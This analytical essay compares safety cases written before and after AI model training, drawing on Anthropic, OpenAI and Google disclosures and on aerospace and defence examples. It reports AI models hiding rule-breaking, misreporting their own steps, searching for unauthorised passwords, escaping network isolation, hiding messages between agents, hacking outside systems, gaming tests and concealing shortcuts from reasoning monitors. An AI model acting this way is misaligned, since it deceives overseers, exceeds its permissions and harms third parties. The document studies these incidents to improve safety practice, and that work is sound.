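Late: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48

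In this example, the early cases look much better, although timing itself has no effect. The difference would disappear if researchers compared only systems with equally complete records.

Whether researchers should remove the influence of missing records depends on why the records are missing. If the manufacturer lost them in a fire, the loss has nothing to do with the safety case. But if nobody wrote down the designers' reasons because nobody was preparing a safety case, the missing records are part of the harm of writing the case late. Removing their influence would then hide the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

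Researchers comparing early and late safety cases should account for systems that would be expensive to alter at any stage, such as a reactor whose parts all depend on one another. They shouldn't adjust for the extra expense of altering a system after it is built, because that expense is part of the effect of writing the safety case late.

Some differences between old and new systems favour late safety cases. An old system has an operating record and experienced users, and its owners may already have corrected its worst faults after accidents. New systems are more likely to use unfamiliar technology. Habli and colleagues describe a model in the Ministry of Defence's 2007 standard in which a safety case for such technology needs more argument, evidence and independent scrutiny. An early safety case for an unfamiliar system could therefore be weaker than a late one for a simple pump, even if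 starting early had improved it.

Good management is another possible explanation. A company that begins its safety case on time may also train its staff well, test thoroughly and listen to complaints. Its systems might be safer even if it wrote the safety case last.

Smaller experiments could separate some of these causes. Rae proposed testing how well reviewers find errors, and whether telling them that a system is probably safe makes them worse at it. Researchers could adapt this to timing by giving engineers the same flawed design, telling half of them that it exists only on paper and the other half that 50 aircraft are already flying with it. If the second group reported fewer faults or recommended fewer changes, the records and technology could not explain the difference, because both groups would have seen the same ones. The experiment would not reproduce the cost of grounding a real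 fleet or commanders' requests to return it to service, so it would probably understate the pressure on people who write late safety cases.

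## AI models: safety arguments written after training is finished

Engineering companies rarely publish the details that researchers need to compare early and late safety cases, but some AI companies do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several long safety arguments since 2025, mostly about models that its staff or customers were already using.

### How a model is made

A large language model learns in two phases. In pre-training, it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. This phase is long and expensive, and gives the model most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader, often another program, rewards the better attempts.

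Developers save snapshots of the model during training and test them. Once a snapshot seems good enough, they deploy it internally, and staff begin using it for their own work. After more training and tests, they deploy a later version to customers.

A developer could write a safety argument at any of these stages, but most published ones date from the last two. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also focuses mainly on deployment. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capabilities, and during development only if the capabilities are "Critical".

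### Safety cases for the decision to deploy

The emphasis on deployment goes back to two papers from 2024 that brought safety cases into AI research. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) quote both papers' definitions in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Clymer and colleagues (2024) described a safety case as an organised argument that deploying a system in a particular setting probably won't do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues (2024) cited the Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition, which calls for an argument that a system is safe for a given application, but changed the wording to "safe enough to deploy in a given way".

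Both groups justified the method by pointing to its use in older industries. Clymer and colleagues relied on the review of six British industries by Sujan and colleagues, who found no firm evidence that safety cases made regulation more effective.

Clymer and colleagues limited their safety case to a "deployment window", a set period of use. They wrote that they focused on deployment decisions, but that developers could adapt the framework to decide whether to continue training. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute then built templates from the framework. One sets out an inability argument, that a model is not capable enough to help with a serious cyber-attack. Another sets out a control argument, that the safeguards around a model would prevent harm even if the model tried to cause it.

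It was reasonable to focus safety cases on deployment, because a company with a trained model has to decide what to do with it. Work on such a case can still start early. In the old defence scheme, the operational safety case also concerned entry into service, and engineers had been preparing it since the requirements stage. But an inability argument is difficult to start early, because nobody can test what a model is unable to do until it exists.

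### Claude Opus 4: an argument five months after release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first risk report, used evidence gathered up to 20 August and was finished on 26 October. Anthropic presents it as practice for obligations the company might have later. No decision depended on the report, which Anthropic described as not "load-bearing".

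The question was whether Opus 4 might, by its own actions, contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding security holes in code. Anthropic made three claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It cannot reliably hide what it is doing during such tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

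For the second claim, testers gave the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it had to complete unnoticed. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning first, it never managed to avoid mentioning the side task. For the third, Anthropic ran more than a dozen kinds of behavioural test and spent hundreds of hours on conversations with the model. The same methods had also found the faults that researchers deliberately trained into models.

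Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It gave no probability, because its staff could not agree on one. The engine controller team described by Kelly and colleagues could at least compare its design with a target of 10⁻⁶ failures per flight hour.

The safety argument did not lead to any changes in Opus 4. Anthropic edited the argument after reviews by its own staff and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but the edits described the existing situation more clearly and added no safeguards. METR (2025) reports that its review also went through several revisions.

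The review affected how Anthropic trained later models. A model's written reasoning helps people monitor it, as long as training has not taught the model to leave out suspicious thoughts. METR's questions revealed that people at Anthropic had misunderstood one another about how much training had pressured Opus 4 to do this. The company was already moving away from such training, and it says that working with METR sped up some of the changes.

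By the time the report came out, Anthropic had released two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it decided that the argument covered neither. Developers replace models so quickly that a safety argument that comes too late for one model can still be early for the next. Similarly, some changes to the EPR reactor came too late for Flamanville but in time for later plants.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a review before staff use

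Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next large step in capability, would be very capable. Anthropic explains in the model's system card, a technical description published on 7 April 2026, that it therefore introduced a 24-hour review before giving most staff access to the first usable version. During the review, a team looked for signs that the model might damage the company's own systems.

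The team ran about a dozen kinds of test at once. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy, but it refused. The team found that the model sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, but saw no sign of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Staff began using the model on 24 February.

Anthropic then saw a few dozen significant incidents. When asked to stop one evaluation, an early version of the model stopped all similar evaluations, including other users', despite warnings to be careful. Other early versions searched for passwords they had not been given. In a few cases the model broke a rule and then tried to hide that it had done so. Anthropic admits that the 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour and that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it let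 staff use them.

The arithmetic helps to explain why. Anthropic estimates that the concealment occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At exactly that rate, the calculation used for the Nimrod gives the number of conversations needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case:

3.0 ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 300,000

Even that number would be enough only if the tests resembled real work. The incidents came from long sessions on networked computers, and such sessions are hard to imitate in Anthropic's automated tests.

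Anthropic responded to the misbehaviour in early versions by changing how it trained the model. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes new reinforcement learning exercises that penalised the model for giving itself extra permissions, taking destructive shortcuts and doing much more than the user had asked. Some exercises began with the misbehaviour already under way, so that the model learned to admit it and avoid making things worse. In the final version, Anthropic saw no misbehaviour as severe as in the early ones, although the model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

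Anthropic published its safety argument for Mythos Preview on the same day as the system card, six weeks after staff began using the model. The argument has two parts: the model is unlikely to attempt serious sabotage, and monitoring and security would probably stop an attempt. The company rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model had improved during those six weeks because of what happened when staff used it, and the written argument recorded the improvement afterwards.

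Anthropic also recorded in the argument an error that it did not undo. In about 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes, the programs that graded the model had access to its private reasoning, which could have taught it to make the reasoning look good. Two earlier models had the same problem. Anthropic does not know how much this affected Mythos Preview. It decided that the error was not a significant danger at the model's level of capability, but that standards allowing such an error would be too low for more capable models.

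This is close to what Kelly feared from late safety cases, since the writers had to defend a model with a known fault in its training. But the safety cases he called "apologetic" avoid uncomfortable truths, and Anthropic published this fault. METR had raised a closely related problem the year before, which suggests that lessons from one late argument do not reliably carry over to the next model.

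### Regular reports on all models

In February 2026 Anthropic also published the first in a series of risk reports on its models in general, which it plans to issue every three to six months. The most capable model covered in the report was Claude Opus 4.6. Staff started using the much more capable Mythos Preview that same month, so the report was soon out of date as an account of the models used inside the company.

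Outside reviewers got Anthropic to revise its arguments. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. The visible result was a clearer or fuller argument, as it was for most of HSE's questions to offshore operators.

The second general report came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), suggests several possible reasons: Model 2 may be too specialised or too dangerous to sell, or its release might help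 competitors. We therefore can't credit the decision to the safety argument.

Anthropic begins its August argument by claiming that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. It acknowledges that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. It then lists eight ways in which a model could contribute to catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. thezvi objects that ruling out these eight does little to rule out a danger nobody listed, particularly if the company designed its safeguards with those eight in mind.

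He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model. During one evaluation, the models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Another disclosure concerned safeguards that were not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases that described old aircraft "as designed", and an AI company can make the same mistake if it describes its filters as designed without checking that they are running. Reissuing the safety argument at least gives the company a regular occasion to check.

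### The critique from safety engineers

In March 2026 Feakins and two colleagues published the most detailed criticism of safety arguments written after an AI model is trained. All three work at the University of York, where Kelly and McDermid developed much of the safety case method. One of them, Ibrahim Habli, also co-wrote the 2020 warning that safety cases lack evidence.

Some critics argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting the practice behind it. In older industries, developers work on a safety case from a system's first requirements to its disposal. AI developers usually write one after development and argue that the model is safe because they cannot find anything wrong with it. The critics think developers should be able to show that a model is safe because they made careful decisions throughout its development.

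If this is right, it also undermines the reason for using safety cases. Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues recommended the method because it had worked in other industries, but that experience is no evidence that the AI version will work if AI developers leave out what those industries do. Feakins and colleagues say that in that case the researchers should find another name for presenting evidence at deployment.

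They think the narrow version has already misled people. Bowen and colleagues take the Ministry of Defence's 1997 standards to mean that once a developer has one compelling safety case, "testing can stop". One of those standards contained the scheme of preliminary, interim and operational safety cases, so this is a poor reading of it.

The paper's alternative is an argument in which developers show how they controlled each hazard during development, at deployment and afterwards. But its worked example shows how difficult it is to control hazards during development. A model can help to make chemical and biological weapons because its pre-training text covers the relevant science. According to the paper, developers cannot remove this ability completely because there is too much text. The paper proposes reducing the risk by training the model on human preferences, and then training it to reason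 about safety rules before answering. Both measures belong to post-training, so even here most of the safety work comes after the model has acquired the dangerous knowledge.

The critique also fits the research papers better than the latest company reports. Anthropic's argument for Mythos Preview has a long section on training. Before reinforcement learning, the company checked its exercises for rewards that could teach the model to seek power. An early version of Mythos Preview scored each exercise out of 100 and gave none more than 18. People looked at every exercise that scored above 5, and at the 0.3 per cent that the model failed to score. This is evidence about how the developers made the model, although the model itself did much of the checking.

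### The comparison with aircraft engines

Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft engines. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Manufacturers do run tests, such as simulated bird collisions, but these are only one part of the argument that an aircraft is safe.

As with the Chinook's cockpit software, testing alone cannot show that a dangerous failure in an AI model is rare enough, so engineers need other grounds for confidence. With a metal part, for example, they know how strong it is, how much stress it will bear and what happens if it breaks.

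Tests of AI models are also weaker evidence than tests of engines because a model, unlike an engine, may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview, it found signs in about 29 per cent of conversations from the main behavioural tests that the model was considering whether it was being tested. The model had usually not mentioned this.

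A record of careful design decisions is weaker evidence about an AI model than about an engine, so it is a less convincing replacement for tests. If an engine designer makes a disc thicker, a colleague can calculate how much stronger it will be before anyone cuts the metal. An AI developer who removes some documents from the training data has no comparable formula for how the model will behave, and has to train a model and test it. This will remain so at least until researchers can predict the effects of such decisions much better.

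Engineers also depend on experience more than the comparison suggests. The engine controller team, for example, planned to rely partly on requirements already proven on similar engines. Anthropic makes the same kind of argument when it points out that earlier Claude models did not turn out to have hidden dangerous goals. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because that model differed unusually widely from the previous one. An engine manufacturer would need the same caution with a design that differed as much from its predecessor.

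The engine comparison is a good reason for developers not to base a safety argument on clean test results. It does not show that they would have much better evidence if they had started writing the argument earlier. The main benefit of starting early may be the chance to choose a different design.

### When a model's design is fixed

One reply to the critique is that a trained model is still unfinished. A company can train it further, restrict it or decide not to release it, so a safety argument written after training may still come before the important decisions.

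How good this reply is depends on which part of the system has to change:

| Part of the system | When it is easiest to change | What a later change involves |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and pre-training data | Before pre-training | Another long training run |
| Trained behaviour | During post-training | More training and new tests |
| Filters, monitoring and standing instructions | While the developer runs the model | New software, perhaps with more false alarms |
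| Who may use the model and for what | While the developer runs the model | Lost income or slower work |
| Weights that anyone can download | Before publication | Nobody can recall the copies |

There is plenty of evidence for the middle rows. Anthropic changed how Mythos Preview behaved after staff had started using it. After releasing Opus 4, the company found that the model became too encouraging towards simulated users with delusions in long conversations, and changed the model's standing instructions. Anthropic (2026) later released one new model in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the model was so capable.

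Post-training can also have large effects. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. In that work, extra training cut the rate of scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent.

Changing a model is also easier than changing an aircraft. To add a second brake control unit to 200 aircraft, engineers have to open up each one. A company that runs its own model can replace every copy in use with the corrected version. But if the company has published the model's weights, anyone who has downloaded the old version can keep using it.

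Changing a system in response to a test can also make the test less reliable. The fault tree is still a fair way to check a design after designers add a second brake unit, but a model trained on the situations in which it misbehaved may learn to behave well only in those situations. It then passes the test, and the safety argument looks stronger than it should.

Anthropic tries to prevent this by keeping three sets of material apart. It does not train against its main audits and monitoring. If they reveal a problem, researchers build a simple, separate test for it and use that test to compare possible remedies. The data for the remedy comes from a third source. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic designed the new exercises to differ from both its evaluations and the work in which the incidents had occurred. The procedure is sensible but slow. Anthropic needed several months to develop a remedy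 after earlier models attempted blackmail in tests.

The critics' case is strongest for the first row of the table. If a model has learned something dangerous in pre-training, later training may only teach it not to use that knowledge. To be confident that the knowledge is gone, the developer might have to train a new model. By then the developer is in a similar position to the owners of old North Sea platforms, who moved living quarters and added refuges but left the risers where they were.

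### Abilities that appear late

Developers can also reply that they do not know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Mythos Preview improved faster than Anthropic had expected from its earlier models. When Anthropic discovered that the model could find and exploit unknown security holes in major operating systems without help, it decided to offer the model only to a small number of partners for cyber defence. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction.

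OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited staff use of a model trained to work for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests and improve the model's training. A safety case completed before staff tried the model would have left out these failures.

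These examples justify adding to a safety argument after training, but they are a weaker reason for starting it then. Anthropic had seen earlier models, and then Mythos Preview, exploit loopholes in their training exercises, but it could not tell how serious this would be in real use. A preliminary safety case could have listed reckless shortcuts as a hazard and included a plan for a longer trial on realistic tasks before most staff got access. Engineers working on a new aircraft also lack test results at first, and they write down what they will need to find out.

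A model's abilities can be hard to measure even after training is finished. Anthropic's February report concluded that its models posed very little risk of speeding up research to a dangerous degree, partly because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. The model did too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

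### Training costs, release dates and competitors

People often continue with a project because they have already spent a lot on it, even if stopping would be better. Economists call this the sunk cost fallacy. Developers may be tempted to do this with a trained model, but some costs of changing a model are not sunk.

Take an imaginary model that cost $500 million and three months to pre-train, and that will earn $200 million a month once released. Reviewers find a fault. A new round of post-training, costing $20 million and half a month, would probably correct it. Pre-training a new model on different data would do so more reliably. Ignoring the post-training that a new model would also need, the two remedies cost:

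Post-training: 20 + 0.5 × 200 = $120 million

New pre-training: 500 + 3 × 200 = $1,100 million

The first $500 million is sunk and should not affect the choice. But the company can legitimately consider that the more reliable remedy still costs about nine times as much as the other. Before pre-training, the same improvement might have needed only different data. A company that correctly ignores sunk costs can therefore still accept a weaker remedy because it found the fault late.

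Models also have short commercial lives, which makes an expensive correction harder to justify. A manager may prefer to wait for the next model, just as the Ministry of Defence could always cite the Nimrod's coming retirement as a reason to put off changes. But later models can inherit faults from earlier ones. Anthropic trains new models partly on conversations written by older ones, and it traces one possible influence on Mythos Preview's reasoning back through several generations of such conversations.

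Deadline pressure affected the 24-hour review. Anthropic says the short time encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures. The review was still an improvement, because staff could previously use a new version as soon as it passed the tests run during training. A longer review would have delayed the benefits of a very useful tool, but some of the incidents might have happened in a small trial instead of across the company.

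Competition gives developers another reason to proceed. A company can argue that its model adds little to the danger if rivals will release something similar anyway. Such additions build up. If five companies each create an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the combined chance is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 per cent

Anthropic has taken some account of this. For Mythos Preview, it estimated both how much risk it added to the risk from other companies and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. It called both very low. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have generally made good decisions about releases. But he expects that if a company's model crosses one of the company's own risk thresholds in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the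 threshold or find a way around it. He wants it to be much harder to relax a rule while a release is pending.

The decisions on Mythos Preview and Model 2 show that a company can give up selling a finished model, but they are weaker evidence that it can stop using one. Anthropic's staff continued to use Mythos Preview for research, coding and security, and Model 2 is for internal use. The dangers that the safety arguments address, such as sabotaged research and hidden flaws in code, come largely from use inside the company. For those dangers, the important date for Mythos Preview was 24 February, and keeping the model from the public did little to reduce them.

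Someone with the authority to block a release can counter some of these pressures. METR can criticise Anthropic's arguments but cannot stop a release. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the board can halt releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about the company's governance, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information before the final review had held models back on other occasions.

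## AI models: safety arguments that begin before training ends

The power to block a release cannot prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, models that OpenAI had cut off from the internet managed to reach it. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises what the company later disclosed. The models wrote files to an internal service that supplied software components, and used those files to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They reached the internet through the same service and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

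Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a safety case for release would not have covered it. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, says such risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

Before training ends, a developer can argue that the training run is safe to carry out, given what the partly trained model might do. The developer can also argue that the run will produce a model people can use safely. Defence projects separate these two arguments too. The Ministry of Defence's report for demonstration trials had to show that the trials were safe, while a preliminary safety case could lead engineers to change the design.

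### What a preliminary safety case could contain

Kelly's outline of a preliminary safety case, with plans where the results will go, would suit an AI model quite well. It might have five parts:

- the abilities the developer expects, estimated from earlier and smaller models, and the uses it has in mind
- the hazards that could follow, including hazards during training
- limits on the training data and methods, with the reason for each
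- the evidence the developer will collect, and when
- the results that would make it stop or change the run

The forecast of a model's abilities will often be wrong. Mythos Preview, for example, improved faster than Anthropic had expected. But a wrong forecast is still useful if the developer has written it down, because staff who see a result outside the expected range know to recheck the rest of the safety argument.

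Some limits on how an AI model is built are practically impossible to add later. Feakins and colleagues suggest that managers should consider the risks of a new architecture before anyone builds it. Their example is a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Once a company has trained such a model, it cannot make the reasoning readable with a software update.

The developer also has to decide which system the safety argument covers. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. A boundary that is too small leaves some risks unaddressed, and one that is too large makes the engineers responsible for things they can't control. For a model in training, the boundary should probably include the computers it runs on and the internal services it can reach. That boundary would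 have included OpenAI's component service.

Long, a doctoral student in safety research at York, doubts that the usual methods work for very capable AI, because applying them soon raises unsolved scientific problems. He also notes that safety engineers normally consider a system's intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. AI developers can't leave them out, because some of the worst hazards come from people who want to cause harm.

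### Help with biological weapons, from data to release

Before a model exists, its developer can do most of the work of identifying and prioritising the ways someone without specialist training might use it to make a biological weapon. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, staff used published research, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement to look for situations in which the model could give an attacker substantial help. Their estimates of the harm are "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data, but they are good enough to show which scenarios deserve attention first.

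Next, the developer has to choose what the safety argument will rest on. It can argue that the model lacks the knowledge to help, or that the model has the knowledge but users can't get it out. If the developer plans to publish the weights, filters and access rules won't support the argument, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. The argument then depends on the model lacking the knowledge, which a skilled user could train back in. The developer therefore needs to know how it will release the model before it chooses the pre-training data.

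GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five kinds of safeguard: filtering the pre-training data, post-training, monitoring, access control, and testing before deployment. A preliminary safety case would state how much protection the developer expects from each.

Start with the filter. Imagine a collection of 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 contain dangerous detail. The filter removes 99 per cent of these and, by mistake, 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones:

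Dangerous documents left: 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

Harmless documents removed: about 10,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 10 million

Only about one in a hundred of the removed documents was dangerous. If all the harmless documents removed came from a set of 50 million on biology, the model would lose a fifth of that set, which would make it much less useful to doctors and researchers.

A slower, more careful check of the removed documents could restore most of the harmless ones. Suppose it restores 95 per cent of them and wrongly restores 2 per cent of the dangerous ones. The model then loses only 1 per cent of its biology training data, but the number of dangerous documents in that data rises from 1,000 to about 3,000. The developer has to train models to find out whether 3,000 documents are enough to teach a model something dangerous.

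It can do this cheaply with two small models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Suppose the pair costs $10 million. In the earlier imaginary example, correcting a fault after training cost $1,100 million with new pre-training or $120 million with more post-training. The experiment pays for itself if the chance that it prevents the late correction is above:

10 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 0.9 per cent, if the company would pre-train again

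10 ÷ 120 ≈ 8.3 per cent, if it would accept more post-training

A company that expects to settle for the weaker remedy therefore has less financial reason to run the experiment. The experiment is also technically limited because small models may be too weak to help with a weapon, whatever their training data included, so the developer should compare the two models' knowledge as well as their ability to complete a dangerous task.

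Supervised fine-tuning follows pre-training. In this early part of post-training, the model learns to imitate worked examples, including examples of refusing dangerous requests. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pre-training and fine-tuning together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers warn against assuming that this holds for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. Where it does hold, a developer could test refusals right after fine-tuning and correct the examples before paying for a long run of reinforcement learning.

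The preliminary safety case should also say which test result would halt the run. Suppose outside biologists agree that a score of 60 on their test would be dangerous. The score may rise by up to 4 points a week, the developer tests the model every two weeks, and marking takes another week while training continues. A model that scores just below the limit today could gain 12 points before anyone can act on the next result, so the developer should stop at:

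60 − 4 × (2 + 1) = 48

If abilities can jump suddenly, even this margin may be too small. The rule is also worthless if the model can recognise the test and deliberately do badly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signs that a model is deliberately doing badly would be a good reason to pause training even when its scores are low.

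When staff begin to use the model, the main safeguards are classifiers, programs that recognise and block dangerous questions or answers. OpenAI runs the same classifiers for its staff as for the public. The safety case should include a regular check that the classifiers are switched on, since Anthropic's were off for some contractors for eleven months. At release, the developer can reserve the most sensitive abilities for vetted users, as OpenAI does with its life sciences model, Rosalind.

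For this hazard, the cost of waiting varies a great deal from one choice to another:

| Choice | Before training | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Remove dangerous text from the data | Run a filter | Pre-train a new model |
| Keep test questions out of the data | Search for them and delete them | Write new questions, because the old scores are unreliable |
| Record what the filter removed | Store a list | Reconstruct it, if the original data still exists |
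| Teach the model to refuse | Add examples to the planned fine-tuning | Train again and repeat the tests |
| Block dangerous answers with a classifier | Nothing to test it on yet | Similar cost, unless others have the weights |
| Restrict sensitive abilities to vetted users | A decision on paper | Lost customers, and impossible for published weights |

The last two rows help explain why companies put so much of their effort into safeguards around the finished model. They can add classifiers and access rules late without wasting much. The first three rows are the strongest reason to write something down before pre-training, and two of them require almost nothing at that point.

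### OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and release

After the July incident, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It also postponed its largest planned training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company's explanation that it would first use smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", meaning evidence that a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI therefore delayed training for lack of evidence, which had often been a reason to delay a release.

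On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach the company's "Critical" level, because it could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's rules therefore required safeguards during the model's development too.

Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The company would like these documents to become full safety cases but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

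OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now handles a model from training to release. The company divides this process into research, staff use, and release stages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

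During research, OpenAI keeps the model away from the internet, has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and monitors everything its most advanced research models do, rather than relying on the model's good behaviour. Once staff can use the model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI has to rely much more on alignment. Before giving staff access, it tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the model would behave. Before release, it adds more tests, some by outsiders, and looks again at the alarms set off during staff use.

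The isolation has failed once since July. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task that involved searching found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

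OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time people need to decide whether to give the order, which may have been the longer delay in September. To address that delay, the company has made the system pause the work automatically when a model reaches the internet.

These measures affect training to very different degrees:

| Measure | What OpenAI needs to show | Effect on training |
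|---|---|---|
| Hold on the largest planned run | Smaller runs give enough evidence of alignment | Delays the run and can change its methods |
| Proposed documents for reinforcement learning | It is safe to continue the run | Can stop or change a run in progress |
| Review before staff use | The model behaves as intended and people can monitor it | Gates the next step, though a failure may lead to more training |
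| Review before release | The model and its safeguards can withstand wide use and misuse | Gates the next step |

The reviews have had consequences, since OpenAI says it delayed some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because it needed longer to bring them up to its standards. But even the proposed documents concern reinforcement learning, which comes after the model has learned most of what it knows. In the biological example, OpenAI could satisfy every measure in the table without anyone reviewing its choice of pre-training data. Most of the research-stage evidence is also about containment, so it shows that a run can't easily do harm but gives little indication of whether the resulting model will be safe.

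OpenAI also judges its own evidence. Under its 2025 framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can approve or reject the recommendations. On Ajax, the official who weighed the experts' warnings was also responsible for delivering the vehicle.

Anthropic has checks at comparable points. Its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview came before most staff got access, so it could only delay that access. Its search for training exercises that might reward a model for seeking power came before reinforcement learning, when the company could still drop an exercise. Google restricts its training methods, and one of its own mistakes shows why.

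### A training error that spoiled the evidence

Models often take shortcuts during reinforcement learning, earning the reward without doing the task properly. A model told to repair a program might alter the test so that the broken program passes. Developers catch many of these shortcuts by reading the model's written reasoning, where the model may openly plan them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have thought it a success.

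Imagine that a monitor reads only the reasoning and finds 100 shortcuts. The true number would be:

Before the error: 100 ÷ (1 − 0.112) ≈ 113

After the error: 100 ÷ (1 − 0.364) ≈ 157

The monitor would have missed about 13 shortcuts before the training error and 57 after it, although the monitor itself had not changed. The error would have made a safety argument that relied on this monitor much weaker, and the argument's writers could not have discovered this by testing the monitor on an older model.

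Google could measure the problem only because it had a way to find shortcuts that the model had not mentioned. A developer that relied only on reading the reasoning would have seen just the 61 per cent fall. Developers should therefore plan their evidence before the training run. A developer that intends to rely on written reasoning can check automatically that no penalty or reward depends on that text, and can set up a separate way to detect shortcuts, such as comparing the files before and after each task. Once training has gone wrong, the developer may have to return to an earlier snapshot and repeat the work.

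Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This rule limits training itself, unlike a review done afterwards. Anthropic's similar error with Mythos Preview suggests that a company that adopts the rule also needs to check that it is following it. OpenAI now evaluates, both during training and before release, how easily people can monitor a model.

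Most of the evidence Google publishes still comes from tests of the trained model. The Argon safety report gives roughly one page to training as a protective measure and twelve to the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Page counts are a poor guide to how much work Google did, but an outside reader has far more material for checking the test results than for checking the training decisions.

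### One safety case or several

Hilton and colleagues (2025) propose that developers write a separate safety case for pre-training. Feakins and colleagues object that this would divide the argument into components even though the stages of training affect one another. They think a divided argument would lose the main advantage of a safety case, which is that it lets people judge the system as a whole.

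The stages of development interact. In Google's training run, an error in reinforcement learning damaged evidence that somebody might have used months later to justify a release. Whether 3,000 dangerous documents matter also depends partly on how well the later safeguards work. If one team finished a pre-training case and moved on, the people writing the release case might never learn its assumptions.

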